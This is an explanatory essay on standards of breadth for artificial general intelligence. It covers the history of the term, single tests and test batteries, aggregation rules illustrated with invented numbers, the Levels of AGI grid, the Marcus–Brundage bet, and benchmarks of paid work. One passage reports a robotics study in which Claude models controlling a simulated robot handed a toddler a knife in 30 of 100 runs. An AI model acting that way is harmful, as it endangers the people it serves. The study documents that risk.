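# How Broad Must Artificial General Intelligence Be? Standards of Performance Across Tasks and Domains

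## What a standard of breadth has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities at about human level or above. Many researchers and companies name it as their goal but disagree on how broad its abilities must be. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks or domains in which a system reaches a stated level. Depth, or performance, is how well it does a given task compared with people. A system can easily have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while the first large language models (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly. Musser (2026) describes this contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and reports a statement from the company OpenAI that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with the model it released that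 September. He adds that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Where the word "general" came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud was worried about arms races between states whose factories and armies could run without people, and he used the phrase for the software that would run them. He meant AI systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious. He also did not propose a test,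 list the phases, or say how many of them a system could fail at and still qualify.

The term spread through a separate suggestion by Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and wrote to friends for a less controversial title. Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg wrote with his present colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts the date at 2001.

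In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", such as programs for chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI would solve complex problems "in a variety of different domains", but they don't say how many. They also concede that human intelligence is "not all that general". People are quick at vision, language and social life, for which evolution equipped them, and slow at tasks such as abstract probability. Goertzel calls the word "general" problematic for a similar reason, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. If no system is totally general, "general" can only mean general enough. Human abilities are the obvious yardstick, but a standard based on them must still specify how much of the human range a system has to cover.

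### Why single tests gave way to batteries

For decades, people tended to treat one hard task as a stand-in for the whole range of tasks. Chess had this role until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess then lost its importance in the debate, and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" to keep machines outside it. A less cynical reading is that chess was a poor sample of other tasks. As Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

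Alan Turing's 1950 test looks much broader, because the interrogator may ask about nearly anything. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Pennachin and Goertzel thought passing was sufficient for AGI but not necessary, because a very intelligent machine without a body might still give itself away in a conversation about having the flu. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the complaints at a 2009 workshop on AGI milestones were that the test set too high a bar and that it measured the wrong thing, since the machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent.

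OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has since passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games with a five-minute limit. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the real person, when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they were not guessing at random.

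Few people took the result as the arrival of AGI. One good reason is that the games tested little knowledge or reasoning. The transcripts show that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style or personality, or the flow of the conversation. Turing's rules allow any question, but the median game had eight messages, and the interrogator chose what to ask. Knowledge could even count against the machine, because verdicts that rested on a witness *not* knowing something were among the most accurate, so a model had to avoid showing knowledge that would give it away. Longer games with trained interrogators would test a wider range of abilities, but whoever trained the interrogators would in effect be writing a list of tasks.

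The best-known physical test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who told an interviewer in 2007 that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee" (quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). A participant at the 2009 workshop turned the remark into a test, and Adams and colleagues published the rules. A robot starts at the front door of an unfamiliar home whose owner has no special knowledge of robots. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and what it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the owner's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but may not receive physical help. Adams and colleagues thought most ten-year-olds could do this with a little experience.

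In the Foresight Institute account, the participant gave an economic reason why one chore should show generality. Hand-coding all the skills would cost more than building a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only sensible way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar domestic chore. This is a guess about how engineers would spend their money, and even if it is right, it covers only domestic chores. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), reported that its humanoid robot was doing tasks there without any new training. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, describes the cleaning as almost free of problems. Cleaning is different from making coffee but close to the ability Wozniak doubted. It is not evidence that the robot can do algebra or keep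 accounts.

The inference fails in the other direction too. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in their written answers. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misread their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% does not estimate a real-world rate, but the written answers still poorly predicted how the same models behaved when controlling the robot.

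Adams and colleagues had already moved to a battery, meaning a set of tasks chosen to cover different abilities. They listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction and simple arithmetic, and seven scenarios in which to test them, including making coffee and learning unfamiliar video games. Together, the tasks for each scenario had to cover all 14 areas. They recognized that a developer could cheat with what they called a "big switch statement", writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a selector that picks the right one. To guard against this, they included tasks that require learning and drew the setting from a broad class (any preschool, for example, rather than one known in advance).

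They also offered rough marks of progress. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas would be interesting, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be almost there. These are percentages of areas, not tasks, and they did not specify what score counts as doing well.

### Five choices

Anyone who uses a battery of tests to judge whether a system is AGI has to fill gaps like that one. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions before proposing their own scale. They found that the definition Legg and Goertzel popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, left open "what tasks?" and "which people?". In practice, a standard of breadth has to specify five things.

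One thing a standard of breadth has to specify is the list of tasks or domains. Gubrud had industrial and military operations in mind. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed using the jobs people do for pay, and Adams and colleagues treat the coffee test as a special case of his idea. Burnell and colleagues use ten cognitive domains, which are broad kinds of mental ability, each measured by several tasks.

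A standard must also specify the comparison group, the people whose results set the human level. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues prefer adults who have the skill in question. Most adults can't read sheet music, for example, so a system that reads it poorly would still beat the typical member of a representative sample but do much worse than the typical musician.

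A standard must also specify the level to reach within that group. A system above the median matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches nearly everyone in it. Requiring the best score in the sample is stricter still, but Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. The group and level together determine the score that counts as human level on each task.

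The aggregation rule combines the results into one verdict. It might count the tasks performed at human level, average all the scores, or use only the score from the weakest domain.

Finally, a standard has to specify the test conditions, including the instructions, the time limit, the tools allowed, and whether the system could have trained on the questions. Burnell and colleagues want held-out tests, whose items stay private, and the same instructions, answer format and tools for people and machines. Conditions alone can decide the outcome. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona, but only 36% of the time when it was given minimal instructions and no persona.

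### Two rules, and two systems that divide them

Much of the disagreement about breadth is between two families of aggregation rule. Suppose a battery has $N$ tasks. Write $s_i$ for the system's score on task $i$ and $h_i$ for the human level on that task. Under a **task-range standard**, a system qualifies if it reaches human level on at least a required share $q$ of the tasks:

$$\frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i \ge h_i}{N} \ge q$$

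Under a **domain-parity standard**, the tasks fall into domains and the system must match people in every one of them. The simplest version compares averages. For every domain $d$, which contains $n_d$ tasks,

$$\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i \in d} s_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i \in d} h_i$$

The averages make sense only if all the tasks share a scale. Here, each task is scored from 0 to 100, and human level is the average human score, which is 50 on every task. The table below uses the ten domains of Burnell and colleagues for a hypothetical battery of 100 tasks, with invented task counts and scores. System A scores 20 on memory tasks and 70 on all others. System B scores 60 on the tasks where it reaches human level and 45 on the others.

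| Domain | Tasks | A: tasks at human level | A: average score | B: tasks at human level | B: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 20 | 20 | 70 | 11 | 53.3 |
| Reasoning | 16 | 16 | 70 | 9 | 53.4 |
| Generation (speech, text, movement) | 14 | 14 | 70 | 8 | 53.6 |
| Perception | 12 | 12 | 70 | 7 | 53.8 |
| Memory | 8 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 52.5 |
| Learning | 8 | 8 | 70 | 4 | 52.5 |
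| Attention | 6 | 6 | 70 | 3 | 52.5 |
| Executive functions (planning, self-control) | 6 | 6 | 70 | 3 | 52.5 |
| Social cognition | 6 | 6 | 70 | 3 | 52.5 |
| Metacognition (knowing one's own mind) | 4 | 4 | 70 | 3 | 56.3 |
| All | 100 | 92 | | 55 | |

With $q$ at 80%, System A passes the task-range standard because it reaches human level on 92 tasks. It fails domain parity because its memory average is 20, while the human average is 50. System B is just above the human average in all ten domains, so it has parity, but it fails the task-range standard because it reaches human level on only 55 tasks. Neither standard therefore implies the other, except that when $q$ is 100%, a system that passes the task-range standard is at human level on every task and so must be at human level in every domain. Even then, a system can have domain parity without reaching human level on every task.

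The 80% rule allows any 20 failures, so a system could pass it while failing every task in memory, attention and executive functions. A system could also meet parity of averages while reaching human level on only ten of the 100 tasks, if it scored 100 on one task in each domain and 48 on all the others.

Both verdicts also depend on how the battery's designer chose and grouped the tasks. If the designer added 17 more memory tasks and System A failed them all, its share would drop to 92 of 117, or 79%, and it would no longer pass the 80% rule. If the designer instead kept the original 100 tasks but moved the eight memory tasks into problem solving, the merged domain would average 55.7, and System A would have parity in all nine remaining domains.

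## Human level on most cognitive tasks

*Levels of AGI* contains the best-known task-range standard. Morris and colleagues call a system a "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. They don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most" or list the tasks.

It is reasonable to require human-level performance on most tasks rather than all of them, because people's abilities are uneven too. An excellent lawyer may be bad at geometry, and we still call her generally intelligent, so a rule that demanded success at everything would exclude every human. A system with broad but imperfect abilities could also change a great deal. Morris and colleagues add that once a system has passed most of a wide set of tests, including tasks that the testers added later, its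 undiscovered failures will probably be too specialized to matter in practice.

### Six principles and a grid

They drew six principles from the nine definitions they reviewed:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality and performance. A chatbot that will discuss any subject but is often wrong does not qualify.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
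4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps anyone from using it.
5. Test realistic tasks that people value, even when they are hard to score automatically.
6. Define a series of levels, as engineers have done for self-driving cars, and not a single finish line.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose columns are narrow and general systems. The examples below come from the authors, who describe the placements as approximate.

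| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
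| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches over most tasks, which is how the 50th percentile and the word "most" come together in the definition of Competent AGI. If $p_i$ is the system's percentile on task $i$ of $N$, its rating is the highest level whose threshold $t$ (50, 90 or 99) satisfies

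$$\frac{\text{number of tasks with } p_i \ge t}{N} \ge q$$

where $q$ is the share that counts as "most". This is the task-range rule again, with the human level on each task set at the $t$-th percentile. A Competent AGI may still be superhuman at some tasks.

The scale is appealing partly because it can accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues put Legg's definition at Competent and the threshold in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, at Virtuoso. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, they were describing what the scale calls Emerging AGI.

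### The 2023 rating

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall.

At least the mathematical part of that judgment is out of date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But the authors do not seem to have published a new rating. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, described the levels as a first step and then proposed their ten cognitive domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reported that systems from around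 2024 still reached only Emerging on the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, still treated Emerging as the framework's placement.

Recent scores alone aren't enough for a new rating. The 97.6% is the share of problems solved, but the grid requires a percentile among people with mathematical skill. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and one of the original ratings shows why. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Their own rule called for a comparison with people who can draw, and beating most of the public doesn't put a system at the 90th percentile of illustrators.

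### The living benchmark and the meaning of "most"

Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks because nobody could enumerate everything a general intelligence can do, and because they thought many organizations and disciplines should be involved in the choice. The test they wanted would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills, and would include open-ended tasks that need human judges. It would also be a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks.

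One objection is that "most" has no meaning until someone counts the tasks and decides how much each one matters. The paper concedes much of this, listing as open questions which tasks to include, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. It refers in one place to passing "the majority" of the benchmark, but elsewhere expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%.

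The difference between those two phrases can move a system by two levels. Suppose a system performs above the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks, between the 50th and the 90th on 25%, and at the level of an unskilled person on the remaining 15%. If "most" means 55% of tasks, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80%, the system is a Competent AGI, because it clears the 50th percentile on 85% of tasks. If it means 90%, the system is only an Emerging AGI.

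Weights matter as well. Suppose that the battery has three groups of tasks and that a different system reaches the Competent level on 95% of the writing tasks, 90% of the mathematics and coding tasks, and 40% of the tasks that involve long videos. Its overall share is the weighted average

$$0.95\,w_{\text{writing}} + 0.90\,w_{\text{maths}} + 0.40\,w_{\text{video}}$$

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights the share is 75%. If writing and mathematics always split the rest of the weight evenly, the system passes an 80% rule only when video carries less than about 24% of the total. It passes a simple majority rule unless video carries more than about 81%. So the objection is serious for a high threshold and fairly weak for a low one. A bare majority survives almost any sensible weighting, but it is also a low bar, and the authors expect the bar to be high.

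They are also inconsistent about what would disprove a claim of AGI. They write that showing a system is not an AGI at some level "simply requires identifying tasks" that people can typically do and the system can't. That would be true if the system had to succeed at all tasks, but under a 90% rule on a set of 1,000 tasks, a critic would need to find more than 100 failures.

A living benchmark could settle these matters by agreement, if some institution had the authority to run it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the framework for using levels, which make it harder to move a single goalpost, but points out that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Whoever revises them therefore has discretion over changes that might alter a verdict. Testers who look for failures will find some, so the share of tasks on which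 a system is judged to reach human level will depend partly on how hard they look.

### Generality by degrees

Another response is to stop asking whether a system is general and ask how general it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the work of Morris and her colleagues as a good starting point, but they want finer distinctions than narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality, plus a null value (G.0) for a system that can't perform a task in any domain:

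| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, without transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Succeed in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
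| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Succeed in the majority of human cognitive task domains | None |
| G.5: Fully general | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

Their purpose is to help governments decide which rules to apply. A specialized system can do harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas a general one can spread a problem from one sector to another. The difference between G.1 and G.3 is therefore useful to governments even if nobody ever agrees on what AGI is.

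The scale does less to answer the objection about "most". The line between G.3 and G.4 is a majority of domains, so someone still has to decide what the domains are and how to count them. G.3 is also very wide, covering systems that manage anywhere from a few domains to almost half of them. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Sonnet with stronger reasoning and the use of tools. The levels also define performance with the terms "master" and "successfully operate", where the grid uses percentiles such as the 50th or 90th.

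Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention one definition with no such gaps. In AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter set out in 2005, generality means performance across all computable problems. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't serve as a practical test.

### Ten tasks, of which eight must be done

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus, a writer on the mind, is a well-known skeptic of generative AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

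They say four of the tasks can be expected of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels in this table follow the order of their list.

| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
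| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, with nothing invented | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Expert |
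| 7 | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, fiction and non-fiction | The very best |
| 8 | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | The very best |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | The very best |
| 10 | Turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best |

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 allow little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had included in an earlier list. Morris and colleagues had said that failing some of the tasks on that earlier list might show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them might not be enough to show that it is.

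Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks by September 2026. He is a party to the bet, and its rules are looser than his remark suggests, because a task can count as done even if nobody has done it. Marcus and Brundage ask their judges to decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost per task, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

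**Films and novels.** *MultivationBench* (July 2026) tests whether models can track what motivates the characters in illustrated stories, which was difficult for all the models it covered. They often named plausible motives but missed others, and most did worse on longer stories, where they had to revise their view of a character as new evidence appeared. Following changes in motive is also part of what the first two tasks require, although illustrated stories differ from feature films. An old snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows a related question on which forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030.

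**Video games.** In February, *AI GameStore* (2026) compared models with people on 100 games. On most of the games where the models made any progress, they scored 10–30% of the median human's result and took 12–18 times as long. They were worst at memory, planning and working out how the game's world behaved. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models that repeatedly played the board game Earthborne Rangers showed little sign of learning from experience.

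GPT-6 Astra then took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions. AGI Society reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. February's results are thus a poor guide to what AI can do now. But the bet covers "almost any" new game, a wider class than one benchmark's puzzles.

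**Obituaries and legal briefs.** The closest evidence on factual writing is for an older model. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how a staff member had Claude Opus 4.5 analyze data and write an article about it. After two rounds of comments, the draft still had so many style and accuracy problems that he would rather have started again. He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5%. Legal briefs pose a similar difficulty because judging whether an argument is persuasive takes a lawyer, even though anyone with a case database can check whether a cited case exists.

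**Code.** The size of a software project is no longer the main obstacle for AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI can often complete enormous projects when the results are easy and cheap to check. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of finishing such projects when they would take a person years, but a 90% chance only when they would take roughly hours or days. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports a similar drop on a broader measure for GPT-6 Astra, which can work unaided for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. The bet's wording, "reliably" and "bug-free", puts the task at the hard end of that range.

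**Books and screenplays.** *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on earlier forecasts, describes work at the lower end of quality, far below a Pulitzer winner. Its author thinks that AI with good supporting software could probably turn a one-paragraph request into a two-hour visual novel (a story game with simple choices) about as good as the trashiest ones on sale.

**Discoveries and proofs.** On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers from the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verified the proof. The result surely has the stature task 9 requires, even though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The problem is the task's condition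 about human involvement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which surveys the month's results in mathematics and physics, also finds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

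Unaided discovery may not be far off. In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company reported that an unreleased model had produced the proposed proof and that it had then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. AGI Society uses this episode to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. The bet similarly bars dividing the tasks among ten completely separate systems, though it allows some tailoring to each task.

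Task 10 looks closest to done. Under a later clarification, a system must formalize 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results already in the formal libraries or within easy reach of them. A system that can formalize a new proof of a famous problem should be able to formalize many of those papers easily, but formalizing all 20 would be a separate achievement.

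The rule of eight means that a system may fail any two of the ten tasks. It could fail films and video games, the only tasks that require it to understand moving images. It could fail books and screenplays, and so be unable to tell a good long story. It could also fail only video games, the one task that directly tests quick learning of something unfamiliar, and still be allowed one more failure. No task on the list tests holding a conversation, managing a project with other people, or remembering a client from one month to the next.

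In other ways the rule is very strict. A system that does all six tasks at the ordinary and expert levels still needs at least two of the four at the very top. If it could also formalize any proof it received, but had never written a great book or screenplay or made a great discovery, it would score seven and Brundage would lose the bet. Those three failures would not count against it at the Competent level on the grid of Morris and colleagues, because the median skilled novelist has not won a Pulitzer.

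## Better than people at most economically valuable work

Marcus and Brundage picked their ten tasks themselves, and another pair of writers would have picked others. An alternative is to take the list from the economy. Employers already divide human work into occupations and tasks and pay for the results, so the list doesn't depend on what AI researchers find interesting. It also comes with wages, which could be used to weight the tasks when judging whether a system is better than people at "most" work.

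In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson argued for general, educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a separate program for each job.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 uses a similar idea, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes this definition alongside several rivals. Outperforming humans is a higher standard than Nilsson's acceptable work, and "highly autonomous" seems to exclude a system that needs a person to check every step. The definition does not specify which humans the system must outperform or how to count the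 work. It also makes no exception for physical jobs. METR's own definition excludes those jobs but requires an AGI to do nearly all other work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months.

### Four ways to count "most"

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations. Everyone works the same hours, and within each occupation every task takes the same amount of time. All the numbers are invented.

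| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks | Tasks AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | $80 | 20 | 18 |
| Accountants | 10 | $50 | 20 | 16 |
| Programmers | 10 | $70 | 20 | 20 |
| Care aides | 30 | $20 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleaners | 40 | $15 | 5 | 0 |

Write $a_o$ for the fraction of tasks in occupation $o$ at which the AI outperforms people, and $w_o$ for the weight of that occupation. The AI's share of the work is then

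$$\frac{\sum_o w_o\,a_o}{\sum_o w_o}$$

- **Tasks.** If the weight is the number of tasks, the AI is better at 56 of 75, or 75%.
- **Hours.** If the weight is hours worked, its share is only 33%, because most people in this economy are care aides or cleaners.
- **Wages.** If the weight is hours multiplied by the hourly wage, its share is 61%.
- **Occupations.** If an occupation counts only when the AI is better at every task in it, the share is one in five, or 20%.

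The same system is therefore an AGI by tasks or wages but not by hours or whole occupations.

Each count has its own bias. The number of tasks depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. Splitting cleaning into 30 tasks instead of five would lower the AI's share of tasks from 75% to 56%, even though neither the AI nor the cleaning had changed. Counting hours or wages avoids that problem, but in a wage count, an hour of a lawyer's time counts for more than five hours of a cleaner's, and unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, counts for nothing.

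Wages also respond to AI. If software can do accounting at almost no cost, accounting will make up a smaller share of what employers pay for. In the extreme case, employers would pay people only for work that AI does badly. A system that had taken over most of the earlier economy would then fail the standard, because it would not outperform people at any of the work they were still paid to do. Anyone who uses this standard should therefore fix the list of work, and its weights, at a particular date.

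### GDPval

The best-known test of paid work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings within each of nine sectors, each of which contributes more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency.

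Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert made in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

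Other professionals from the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with the human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. They graded a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Some graders may have guessed which work came from AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

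In the first results, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the share of comparisons it won or tied, which doesn't mean that it outperforms people at 84.9% of the work in these occupations. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) separate wins from ties for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, whose 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. A win rate also combines how often a model wins with how many tasks it wins on. A model with a 60% win rate might win every comparison on 60% of the tasks and none on the rest, or it might win 60% of the comparisons on every task and so be slightly better than the experts at all of them.

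The sample is also narrow. The graded tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 official task descriptions that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (14%). The test excludes manual labor, communication between people, work that needs proprietary software, and work that relies heavily on knowledge nobody has written down. Wages helped determine which occupations were included, but every occupation supplies the same number of graded tasks, so the headline figure is not a share of wages.

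Another simplification is that each request contains everything the model needs, whereas office workers often have to work out what to do. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to find the missing context. Its failures also varied in severity. Graders rated about 29% of its losing entries as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losing entries were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as giving the wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

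Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that OpenAI, which sells AI, ran the test, and that its graders often disagreed. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. Bias toward OpenAI's own products probably doesn't explain the first results, because a competitor's model scored highest. The concern is more reasonable for the 84.9% result, which OpenAI published when it announced the model that achieved it.

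### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 in all. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects range from architectural plans and animated advertisements to data analysis and video games. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

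Three evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files and eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

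The automation rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July, when evaluators had covered only 218 of the projects, Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) put Fable 5 at 16.1%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

Some of the gain probably comes from better test conditions. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until the agent approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

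The index gives a real example of why the counting method matters. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

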